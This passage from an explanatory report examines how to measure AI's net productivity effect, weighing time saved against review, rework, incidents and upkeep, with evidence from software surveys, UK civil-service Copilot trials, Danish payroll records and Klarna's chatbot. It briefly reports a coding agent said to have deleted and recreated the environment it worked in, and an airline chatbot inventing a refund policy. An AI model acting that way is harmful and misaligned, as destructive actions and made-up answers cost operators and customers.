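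Undo's respondents said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Without a matching figure from before AI, these numbers don't show that costs have moved to later stages, because debugging already took up a lot of developers' time. Undo also chose companies with critical software and complicated code, where trouble is most likely and its own tools are most useful. The survey mainly shows that many engineering leaders now blame AI for some of their outages. They may be right, but they are guessing at causes that even an investigation can struggle to establish.

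### Who or what caused the outage?

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed this account, blaming an employee's mistake in setting access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

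Both accounts could be accurate, because an agent can take a destructive step that overly broad permissions made possible. To judge how much AI contributed, an investigator would need to know how often engineers with the same permissions delete a live environment, and neither account includes that rate. If engineers almost never delete one, the agent added risk, but if they do so regularly, Amazon's explanation is better.

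The three kinds of evidence in this section would also classify the event differently. An engineering leader answering Undo's questions would probably count it as linked to AI. A log based on Amazon's explanation would list it under access permissions. Faros would count it as an incident regardless of the cause. This avoids arguments about blame, but it can't show how many of the incidents would have happened without AI.

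Microsoft said AI agents were not involved in its November 2026 outage. That rules out a case like the one reported at AWS, but a developer could still have used an AI assistant to write some of the code involved, which would be much harder to establish at a company where developers have wide access to AI. Microsoft and Amazon both sell AI coding tools, so they have an incentive to find another cause. But large cloud outages happened before coding agents existed, and suspicion alone is not evidence that AI caused the latest one.

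Finding AI-written code at the scene doesn't settle the matter either. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code, that code would be behind most of the failures caused by new code even if it failed exactly as often as human code. The number to look for is the share of failures that would not have happened without AI. If AI-assisted changes fail R times as often as the same changes would have without it, that share is:

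Extra share = (R − 1) ÷ R

If R is 1.36, the rise in incidents per pull request implied by Faros' totals, about a quarter of the failures in AI-assisted changes would be in addition to those expected without AI. If R is 3.43, Faros' headline figure, about 70% would be. R can't be estimated from a single outage, because it requires comparing many changes made with AI and without it.

### What public incident databases can show

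Two public databases of AI incidents are possible sources of the missing numbers, but both cover all kinds of AI, so a coding agent that breaks a website is listed alongside deepfake scams and car crashes. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects reports, mostly from the press, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds similar events by scanning news articles automatically.

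The databases are useful for finding out what can go wrong and for checking whether a type of failure has happened before. They can't show how often it happens. The number of entries depends on three things at once:

Recorded incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that get reported

Only the total on the left is known. Suppose the number of entries about coding agents triples in a year while use of the agents grows fivefold. If the share of failures reported stays the same, failures per use have fallen by 40%. If journalists have become twice as likely to write about such failures, failures per use have fallen by 70%. If companies have become better at hiding failures, failures per use may have risen.

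Probably only a tiny share of the failures that matter most to the net saving are reported. A bug that takes up three days of a team's time and annoys a few hundred customers won't make the news, and neither will a fault that an AI reviewer catches before release. A company can do better with its own records, because it knows how many changes it merged and can look up every incident that followed. It would still need to record which changes AI helped to write, and to agree on what counts as an incident before counting.

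## Does the same gap appear outside software?

Most office work has no equivalent of a commit history or an incident log, and nobody records the hours spent rewriting a colleague's weak briefing. Researchers outside software have therefore mostly asked people how much time AI saves them and how much time they spend fixing its output. A few have compared these answers with payroll records or with finished work that had been graded.

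### What employees say about rework

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* draws on an online survey in November 2025 of 3,200 people at organisations with at least 150 staff and $100 million in annual revenue. Half were directors or more senior, and the rest were managers or below. Among the second group, 85% said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. Workday's best-known finding is that rework cancels about 37% of the time saved, or nearly four hours in every ten:

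Share lost = hours spent fixing poor AI output from others ÷ hours saved by using AI

Respondents estimated both numbers by choosing ranges, and Workday used the midpoints.

Unlike most self-reports, this calculation includes work passed on to colleagues. But people also rewrote each other's poor drafts before AI, and Workday counted all the rework instead of only the increase. Suppose a manager used to spend two hours a week on colleagues' weak drafts and now spends three, all of it on drafts written with AI. If AI saves her eight hours, the formula subtracts all three, or 37.5% of the saving, although her rework has grown by only one hour, or 12.5% of the saving. The formula also leaves out the time people spend correcting their own AI drafts, unless they allowed for it when they estimated the saving.

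Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently get net-positive results from AI. This doesn't show that most people lose time, because if rework cancels 37% of the saving, respondents as a group kept the other 63%. The 14% seems to come from sorting people into four groups by whether they saved a lot or a little time and spent a lot or a little on fixing. Only people who saved a lot and spent little on fixing count toward it. Someone who saves six hours and spends two on repairs could be placed among the "Low-Return Optimists" while still being four hours ahead.

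Workday, which sells software for managing staff, concludes in its press release *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026) that "reinvesting in people is the fastest way to reduce rework". A single survey can't establish that, because companies that train people well may also be better run in other ways.

The research on "workslop" has a similar sponsor. BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, ran it with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and published it in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' definition of workslop as AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork* reports that 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received some in the previous month, and that each incident took an average of two hours to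 resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents thought 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. Most of it came from peers, but 18% went from staff to their managers.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who had received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 people would come to about $22 million a year. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month, or an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour.

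Recipients also had to guess whether AI had written what they received, so they could easily have counted a dull memo written without AI as workslop and might have missed a polished one with a serious error. BetterUp describes workslop as a leadership problem and offers its own platform as the remedy.

These rework figures are as subjective as the savings they are meant to correct. People misjudge how long their work takes with AI, possibly because they mistake ease for speed. If so, an hour spent fixing someone else's careless document may feel longer than an hour, and surveys would overstate both the rework and the savings. Dividing one estimate by the other doesn't make these errors cancel.

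### Minutes saved in the British civil service

Between October and December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a chatbot to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

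The number comes from one survey question, which 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. The choices ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". As in BNY Mellon's survey, respondents could not say that the tool had made their work take longer. The Government Digital Service counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, which would understate the largest savings, and used midpoints for the other ranges. It cautions readers to consider the figure alongside other research on what such savings are worth.

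Respondents were also keener users than other licence holders. Only 2% had never used Copilot, while Microsoft's usage records showed that around 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If the inactive licence holders saved nothing and the active ones saved as much as the respondents, the average would be about 21 minutes per licence.

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 staff who used Copilot and 2,535 who had no licence for *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison makes this better evidence than a survey of users alone, but staff had volunteered for the licences or colleagues had nominated them, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and the times were still self-reported.

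The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the same cross-government trial, published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* in 2025. The department asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a one-week diary of every task they did with Copilot, and 300 returned usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. For each task, they noted how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss instead of a saving.

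The adjustment cut the average saving by more than half, from roughly 63 minutes per task to 27, when each kind of task is weighted by how often it appeared in the diaries. Neither average accounts for time spent on later repairs. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, and the saving on writing an email stayed at 0.2. The adjustment is probably too severe, since it treats every extra task as worthless, and some must have been useful.

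The evaluators then watched 11 people do short invented tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
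| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With two or three people in each cell, any of these differences could come from one person's skill. Still, this is the only part of the civil service evidence that measures both time and quality. Copilot users made summaries much faster, and the summaries were better. They also made slides nearly eight minutes faster, and could all truthfully have reported that saving, but the slides were so inaccurate that somebody would have had to redo them.

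The Department for Business and Trade concludes that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, which it takes to suggest that bias had little effect. That conclusion is generous, because the two sources differed on some tasks. The diaries recorded a saving on data analysis, where the observed Copilot users were slower and produced worse work. They recorded no saving on presentations, where the observed users were faster but also produced worse work.

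The evaluation is better known for reporting no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity. That doesn't show productivity failed to rise, because measuring it wasn't a main aim and the evaluators collected little data on it. Six colleagues without licences noticed no improvement in the work of those who had them. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

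### Payroll records in Denmark

Denmark's official records of pay and hours allow a check that doesn't depend on memory. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024, covering 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. They linked the answers to the records and compared changes in earnings and hours between people with more and less exposure to chatbots.

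Workers reported saving an average of 3% of their time, or about 13 minutes a day in a 37-hour week, half of what British civil servants reported. Earnings and recorded hours didn't change measurably in any occupation, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 1%. Their revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), keeps the main result but rules out only effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared.

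The result doesn't show that rework offset the saving, because the records contain neither output nor repairs. A worker who finishes a report an hour early might start the next one or correct a colleague's AI-written report. Her recorded pay and hours would be the same in both cases, and the same as if she had saved no time. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the lack of an effect on earnings partly to the modest size of the savings and partly to employers passing little of the gain on to workers in wages. Their revision also finds that work was reorganised around new tasks such as producing content with AI and overseeing it. A survey of time saved may not deduct the hours spent on that oversight.

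Still, the study gives some reason to doubt companies that say their AI savings have already led to shorter hours or higher pay. It found no measurable effect of that kind across these Danish occupations up to about the end of 2024. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the finding may no longer hold.

### Klarna and customer service

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced results from the first month of a customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. According to Klarna (2024), the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, settled their business in under two minutes instead of 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. It expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit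 that year. OpenAI repeats these figures on its own site.

The figure of 700 agents isn't obviously inflated. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would occupy about 2,600 agents handling one customer at a time, though agents usually handle several. Klarna also deserves credit for publishing the rate of repeat inquiries, because they are a later cost that most companies leave out. But the figures cover only one month, and a wrong answer about a refund may take longer than that to cause trouble.

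The comparison with human agents also has a selection effect, because a chatbot tends to answer the easy questions and pass on the hard ones. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested Klarna's chatbot and found that it recited the help pages accurately, then quickly handed him to a person. If people get the harder cases, equal satisfaction scores don't show that the chatbot's service is as good as theirs.

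Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna planned to recruit again so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was small, though many people remember it as the moment Klarna's AI failed. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at that point and that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first".

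By November 2025 Klarna had raised its claims, saying that the chatbot did the work of 853 agents, had saved $60 million, and still satisfied customers as well as people did (CX Dive, 2025). In the same quarter, the company's spending on customer service and operations rose 19% from a year earlier, from $42 million to $50 million. Active customers rose 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. This is a measured gain, but it is much smaller than "853 agents" suggests, and it covers more than the chatbot. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports that operating costs rose 16%, more slowly than revenue, but that figure covers the whole company and is even weaker evidence about the chatbot.

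Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is hard to reconcile with Klarna's satisfaction scores. The scores may average many simple questions that went well with a few difficult ones that went badly. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of a chatbot that couldn't handle more complicated problems. She also wondered how much the savings claims had to do with Klarna's plans to sell shares to the public. The claims moved markets, and shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance fell sharply after the 2024 announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

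Some of the best evidence that AI can raise quality also comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and the agent decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, and customers asked for a manager less often. The most experienced agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

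This wasn't a fully randomised trial, but the results come from the company's records, not the agents' opinions. Self-reported minutes saved would have understated the benefit here because they would have missed the better answers and the managers' time. Klarna's chatbot replaced the agent in most conversations, while with this assistant a person read each suggestion before a customer saw it. That may explain much of the difference, though no study has compared the two arrangements directly.

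### Where errors are likely to surface late

Errors probably surface late most often when work is hard to check and its author hands it to someone else. A support agent usually learns within minutes whether an answer worked, but a reader may act on a wrong figure in a briefing weeks after its author reported the time saved.

The British diaries give some idea of which office work is hard to check. Staff said Copilot's emails took less time to check than their own in 51% of cases, but its slides took longer in 30%. Legal and policy staff, for whom a single word can matter, told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot suited their work less well. Some people said they might check less carefully when they weren't sharing the result.

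How many bad documents it takes to cancel the saving depends on how much time each one saved:

Break-even share = hours saved per item ÷ hours to repair a bad one

The table uses the department's figures for time saved and BetterUp's two hours for each repair. The first four rows come from the adjusted diaries and the last from the observed tasks.

| Work | Hours saved per item | Share of items needing a two-hour repair that would cancel the saving |
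|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.3 | 65% |
| Summarising research | 0.8 | 40% |
| Summarising a meeting | 0.7 | 35% |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 10% |
| Making a slide | 0.13 | 6% |

BetterUp's respondents classed about 15% of the work they received as workslop. At that rate, AI-written documents and summaries would still save a good deal of time, while emails and slides would take more time to fix than they saved. Few emails take two hours to fix, so the fourth row overstates the loss. The last row is more worrying because the slides in the observed tasks were usually poor. These rough numbers suggest that late repairs matter most for small, quick savings, which are also the ones people report most often.

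Some errors reach customers directly, without a colleague seeing them first. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a customer relied on it. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but it had to pay him $880, as Ivanova recounts. A count of conversations handled would have included this one as a success until he claimed the money.

In research, the delay comes from testing. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than their laboratories can test them, the untested ones form a backlog, much like the one reviewers face in software.

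A backlog of untested hypotheses is different from rework, because some of them may be good ideas, and a scientist with twice as many ideas can choose better ones to test. Time is lost if AI produces plausible hypotheses faster than anyone can discard the weak ones, because a laboratory then spends months on an experiment that an hour of more careful thought would have ruled out.

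## What should a full account of benefits and harms track?

To calculate a net saving, a company needs to keep records long after a piece of work is finished and include people who never used the AI tool. The table lists what a software team could record, with benefits in the first four rows and costs in the rest.

| What to track | Measure | Data source | Who gains or pays | Wait before counting |
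|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours saved on work the company wanted anyway | A randomised comparison, or a survey that allows negative answers | The author | None |
| Output that stays in use | Share of changes still live and used | Code history, usage logs | The company, customers | 90 and 365 days |
| Defects prevented | Faults that AI caught and the usual checks missed | Review comments, with a sample checked by hand | Customers, engineers on call | 30 days |
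| Useful work otherwise not done | What a manager would have paid for it | Managers' estimates | The company, customers | 90 days |
| Review | Hours spent reading and checking | A sample of reviewers' time | Reviewers | Until the merge |
| Rework | Hours spent redoing finished work | Repair tickets linked to the original change | The author or a colleague | 30 and 90 days |
| Reverts | Share of changes undone | Code history | Engineers on call | 30 days |
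| Incidents | Number, and hours to resolve | Incident log | Engineers on call, support staff | 30 and 90 days |
| Upkeep | Extra hours on later changes to the same code | Tickets for those changes | Future maintainers | 365 days |
| Tool and computing charges | Money spent | Invoices | The company | One month |
| Lost skills | Time to find a planted fault without AI | A timed exercise | Junior developers, later the whole team | 365 days |
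| Harm to customers and outsiders | Refunds, complaints, unpaid work by volunteers | Support desk, outside projects | Customers, open-source maintainers | 90 and 365 days |

Some rows cover the same event. When the online shop removed its address feature, rewrote it and paid refunds, it had a revert, an incident, several hours of rework and some unhappy customers. It should count each hour only once and use the revert count as a warning sign. If AI review catches faults before release, the rework and incident rows will already be lower, so a separate credit for prevented defects would count the benefit twice. The prevented-defects row still helps to explain why those costs fell.

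A full account should adjust time saved for how much of the output stays in use, because two hours saved on a feature that nobody uses are not worth much. The Department for Business and Trade made a similar adjustment for discarded documents.

Work that nobody would have done without AI is the hardest benefit to value. In METR's example of the engineer, the gain in value fell between the gains on the old day's work (33%) and the new day's work (50%), and METR argues that this generally holds. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a person who divides a fixed number of hours among tasks to get the most value:

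maximise u(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ ≤ T

Here u is the value of the work, x is how many times the person does each task, t is the hours each one takes, and T is the hours available. AI lowers some of the t's. Suppose that doubling all the work doubles its value. With AI, the engineer could do the old mix of work 1.33 times over in a day, so the best choice must be worth at least 33% more than the old mix. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in a day but chose the old one, so the new mix is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

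A company can estimate both limits by asking how long the old work takes now and how long the new work would have taken by hand. If the two estimates are close, the extra work hardly matters. If they are far apart, as with Cadillac tasks, a manager has to judge what the extra work was worth.

The evidence on lost skills is the thinnest. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people at BNY Mellon, and one said that developers who wrote most of the code themselves would know where to look when it failed. A manager worried about how juniors would learn, but likened some of the skills they may no longer need to handwriting. Chen and colleagues suggest asking staff whether they are at risk of skill decay. A timed exercise would give stronger evidence, because people may not notice that their skills have declined.

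### From a label to a published figure

Developers should label a change when they submit it, because much of the evidence of how it was made disappears at the merge. A useful label names the model and says how much of the work it did and whether a person read the whole result. The label has to be in a record that squashing commits won't erase, such as the ticket.

The record should also include the developer's experience and the difficulty of the task. Wittig and colleagues found 44 background factors that researchers had discussed as possible influences on their productivity results, 21 of them in METR's first trial. Only developers' experience, their experience with AI tools, and the complexity of the work came up in more than two papers.

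The company then treats each month's merged changes as a group and adds up the later work on that group after 30, 90 and 365 days. Thirty days is enough to catch the quick repairs, and a year gives something like the shop's change of courier time to happen. The exact periods matter less than using the same ones for every group. On 1 July, an invented team's records might look like this:

| Month merged | Rework hours per 100 changes, first 30 days | First 90 days | First 365 days |
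|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 62 | Not yet known |
| February | 42 | 66 | Not yet known |
| March | 45 | 70 | Not yet known |
| April | 44 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| May | 48 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. May's 48 hours don't show an improvement on January's 62, because May's code has had one month to fail and January's has had three. Adding up all repairs to date would tend to make a company's newest code look the most reliable. Where AI use is growing quickly, much of the AI-written code is new, so this method would tend to overstate its reliability.

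Insurers have a similar problem with claims that arrive years after an accident, and they estimate the missing ones from the pattern in older years. The January to March groups needed 127 hours in their first 30 days and 198 by 90 days, or 1.56 times as many, so May's 48 hours will probably grow to about 75. This assumes that faults take as long to appear as they used to. If the team adds an AI reviewer that removes the obvious faults, a larger share of the remaining ones may be slow to appear, and the forecast will be too low.

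Many of these records start as counts. The company can convert repairs to hours without collecting timesheets from everybody. Each month, it can choose 20 repairs at random, ask the people involved how long each took, and multiply the average by the total number of repairs. The hours can then go into the formula for net saving. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development report* (2026) comes with a calculator for estimating the return in money.

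A full account needs to update the price of AI often. InfoQ, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the cost of running models fell by a factor of 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, so the main burden is now checking, new ways of working and training. But bills have risen because people use far more AI. According to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), the median organisation's quarterly spending rose from about $1,500 in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly $44,000 three quarters later. That is still small beside the payroll of a company with 50 developers, but AI spending would not be small if each developer used $2,400 of AI a day, as the median OpenAI researcher does.

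Some harms are hard to express in money. A company can calculate the cost of refunds after a privacy breach but not what the breach meant to the people affected, so it should report such cases alongside the monetary total.

The published figure also needs a range, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If a team averages one incident a month and nothing changes, the chance of two or more in a given month is:

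P = 1 − 2/e ≈ 26%

If a team normally has one incident a month, two in the first month with a new tool are weak evidence against it. A doubling begins to stand out from chance only after about a year, with 24 incidents against 12.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good model for publishing uncertainty because it gives a range and marks where its conclusions depend on redacted evidence. The newsletter post *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) keeps these cautions in a summary that takes about two minutes to read.

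### Finding a baseline when staff won't work without AI

DORA (2026) says that AI's effect is difficult to measure without an understanding of "before". It also expects most organisations to go through a temporary dip in productivity when they adopt AI, so a company that compares later results with its first months of AI use may overstate the gain. Few companies recorded their repair hours before AI arrived, and DX reports that industry adoption has been above 90% since early 2026. The four designs below don't require anyone to give up AI altogether.

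| Design | What the company does | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Gives a new tool to teams in random order | The effect of adding that tool to current practice | The comparison group disappears when the last team gets the tool |
| Randomising the model or tool | Gives each person one of two AI tools at random | The difference between the tools | No comparison with working by hand |
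| Fixed tasks | Times people on the same set of tasks as new models appear | The change in speed on those tasks | The tasks may not resemble ordinary work |
| Matched teams | Compares heavy and light users with similar histories | The effect of heavier use, if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | The reason some teams use AI less may also affect their results |

A staggered rollout, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, can mislead if a tool's effect changes as people get used to it, because at any moment some teams have had months of practice and others only weeks. The dip DORA expects is one such change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore checks whether trials estimated effects that vary with length of exposure.

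If six teams get a tool one month apart, the company has only five months in which some teams have it and others don't, but it can follow the work from those months for a year. If three teams wrote code with the tool in March and three without it, then the following March the company can compare the defects and rework in the two sets of changes, even though every team now repairs code with the same tool. This works only if each team maintains its own code, so that one team's repairs aren't counted against another. Of the four designs, this one gives the best evidence about later costs, though only for the newly added tool.

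Companies that sell AI tools routinely randomise which model users get. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments in which GitHub randomly selects a small fraction of eligible VS Code users and assigns them to different versions of Copilot. Besides its target measures, GitHub tracks "guardrails", including how many suggestions people accept, dismiss or ignore, and how much accepted text they keep. In an early experiment, these showed that a combined model was doing worse than the separate models it replaced, and the researchers trained it further. None of these guardrails would detect that a suggestion a developer kept had broken a release a month later.

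GitHub does not adjust its significance tests for the number of measures, but a company that tests all twelve rows of the table should. Without an adjustment, if nothing had changed and the rows were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one row appeared significant at the usual 5% level.

Comparing each new model with the last can tell a company whether to upgrade. Three upgrades that each make people 1.2 times as fast would make them about 1.7 times as fast in total. But errors in the estimates also accumulate, and, as in METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, none of the comparisons is with working without AI.

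*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fixed set of 50 tasks. Researchers would estimate once how long each task takes without AI, then time people doing the tasks with each new model. If the tasks take an hour on average with AI, each round costs about $10,000, or two to three times that if two or three engineers do each task. The times without AI are estimates, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. An error in them would distort every model's speed-up by the same proportion, so comparisons between models would still be sound.

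A company can also build such tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. This kind of test helps a manager decide what to delegate, but it doesn't measure how much faster a person works with the model. Outside software, *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute measured AI's effect on common workplace tasks, aiming for a representative sample of the workforce. To measure later costs with fixed tasks, a company would have to keep the finished work and ask other people to build on it, as in *Echoes of AI*.

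Comparing matched teams is the cheapest option because the records already exist. He et al. used matching to study Cursor. The company can match teams on experience, past output and type of product, but now that almost everyone uses AI, the few light users are unusual. They may work on especially sensitive code, or they may have found the tools useless for their job.

A direct comparison with working by hand still requires some people to stop using AI for a while. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would stop people from holding back the tasks they want AI for, but it would put off more of the developers who rely on AI and make real effects harder to detect. Another option comes from METR's survey, in which the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI tools for a month. Some respondents gave a figure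 above their whole estimated pay, and METR considers the evidence weak. It suggests making the choice real by removing some people's access for a month. A company could use this to create a small comparison group, but it would have to pay those people well.

None of these designs solves every problem. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* reports interviews with 16 specialists who had run studies of AI's effect on people. They said that AI systems change quickly, baselines shift, users' skills change, and researchers can't fully control the setting. For example, someone assigned to work without a new tool may use it on a private account.

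### Which rows existing frameworks fill

Companies can base some of these measures on SPACE, a framework that predates AI coding agents. It divides productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. SPACE leaves the choice of measures to each company, so the table marks the rows it could cover as optional.

| What to track | SPACE | DORA's five measures | DX's AI framework | METR's survey advice |
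|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Optional | No | Self-reported | Self-reported |
| Output that stays in use | No | No | No | No |
| Defects prevented | No | No | No | No |
| Useful work otherwise not done | No | No | No | Yes, through questions on value |
| Review | Optional | Partly, within change lead time | No | No |
| Rework | Optional | Yes, as a share of releases | No | No |
| Reverts | No | Partly, within failed releases | Partly, within failed changes | No |
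| Incidents | Optional | Yes, after releases | Partly, within failed changes | No |
| Upkeep | No | No | Partly, through a survey | No |
| Tool and computing charges | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lost skills | No | No | No | No |
| Harm to customers and outsiders | Optional | No | No | No |

DORA's measures are the strongest on failures after release. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends adopting them and considers them more important than ever now that AI helps write code. But they track releases and recovery times, not the hours of everyone involved, and Harvey advises using them for one application at a time. An average across a mobile app and a mainframe, for example, would not describe either one.

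DX's framework comes closest to calculating a net saving, but its "net time gain per developer" is time saved minus spending on AI, with no deduction for review or rework. For the invented team that saved 200 hours of drafting but only 72 hours overall, this measure would start from the 200. The framework does collect some of the missing information, including the share of changes that fail and developers' opinions of how maintainable the code is, but leaves it out of the calculation.

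DX checks that developers' answers about time saved move in the same direction as system records, but this doesn't test whether the number of hours is right. DX does warn that an engineer who saves five hours and spends them in extra meetings has produced no net value.

METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, to ask managers or productivity researchers, and to survey enough people. One of its questions is how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to replace them. Two of the value questions should have given equivalent answers but did not, so a company should publish its exact wording with the result. METR also wants to survey the same people again. They forecast a gain in value of 2.5 times for March 2027, which METR could compare with what they report then.

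Managers may give more grounded answers than people judging their own work, but they often don't see technical debt. A company could use METR's questions for the benefits and DORA's measures for failures, but it would still need its own records of review hours, upkeep and skills.

### Objections to keeping the account

A full account may take more effort than it is worth. Harvey warns that precise data on software delivery might not be worth the initial investment, and suggests starting with conversations or DORA's Quick Check, a short questionnaire. Sampling also reduces the work. If each member of the hypothetical five-person team spends half an hour a month on forms and one of them spends four more hours linking repairs to changes, the account takes 6.5 hours a month, or about 9% of the team's net saving. That time is well spent if the result might change a decision, such as how many licences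 to buy or how much code to merge without review. If the company will renew the tool regardless, most of the effort is wasted.

People will game the measures if managers turn them into targets, as Amazon's leaderboard showed. If a company rewards teams for fewer reverts, engineers can patch a broken change instead of removing it, and the revert rate will fall while the rework continues. Harvey recommends using several measures with some tension between them, which here means recording repair hours as well as reverts. Labels that mark changes as AI-assisted are especially easy to distort. If a manager questions every AI-assisted change or counts them in someone's annual review, developers will choose whichever label looks best. The company should therefore analyse labels by team and keep them out of individual appraisals.

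One objection is that labeling code as AI-written or human-written becomes meaningless when AI writes nearly all of it. This objection is getting stronger as AI's share of code grows. At the companies DX studied, that share rose from 24% at the end of 2025 to 52% by the second quarter of 2026. Once it reaches 95%, the remaining 5% won't be a fair comparison for the rest, because it will be an unusual mix, perhaps of emergency patches and code too delicate to delegate.

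The company can still compare different ways of using AI, for example by comparing changes that a person read in full with changes that only another model reviewed. That comparison has selection effects too, unless the company randomly assigns some low-risk changes to the two kinds of review. The company can also track the team's total hours per useful feature, which requires no labels but can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed.

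AI tools change so quickly that a 365-day figure, like a year-long trial, comes too late to help anyone choose one. The 30-day figures and fixed tasks are better for that. But the company still has to maintain the old code after it replaces the tool, and the annual figure helps it plan for those hours. The annual figure also shows whether the company's earlier forecasts from 30 and 90 days were right.

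### Five measures for a small firm

A firm with eight developers could start with five figures a month:

- hours saved on producing work, from a question that also lets people answer that AI cost them time
- hours spent reviewing
- hours spent repairing changes less than 90 days old
- hours spent on incidents, including support staff's time
- the AI bill, with any refunds to customers added

The first three can go on one form. If the form takes ten minutes, the eight developers will spend a total of 80 minutes a month on it. The net saving is the first figure minus any rise in the next three, minus the bill converted to hours. Without earlier records, the firm can't calculate those rises at first, but it can start keeping records now and compare the months before and after its next change of tool.

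The firm could also choose four developers at random to get the new tool two months before the others. With groups that small, only a very large difference, about two standard deviations, would reliably stand out from chance. The firm would do better to treat its figures as warnings and wait for several months of evidence before drawing a conclusion.

These five figures leave out code maintenance and developers' skills. Once a year, the firm could ask its developers which old code took much longer to change than they expected, and whether anyone on the team still understood it.
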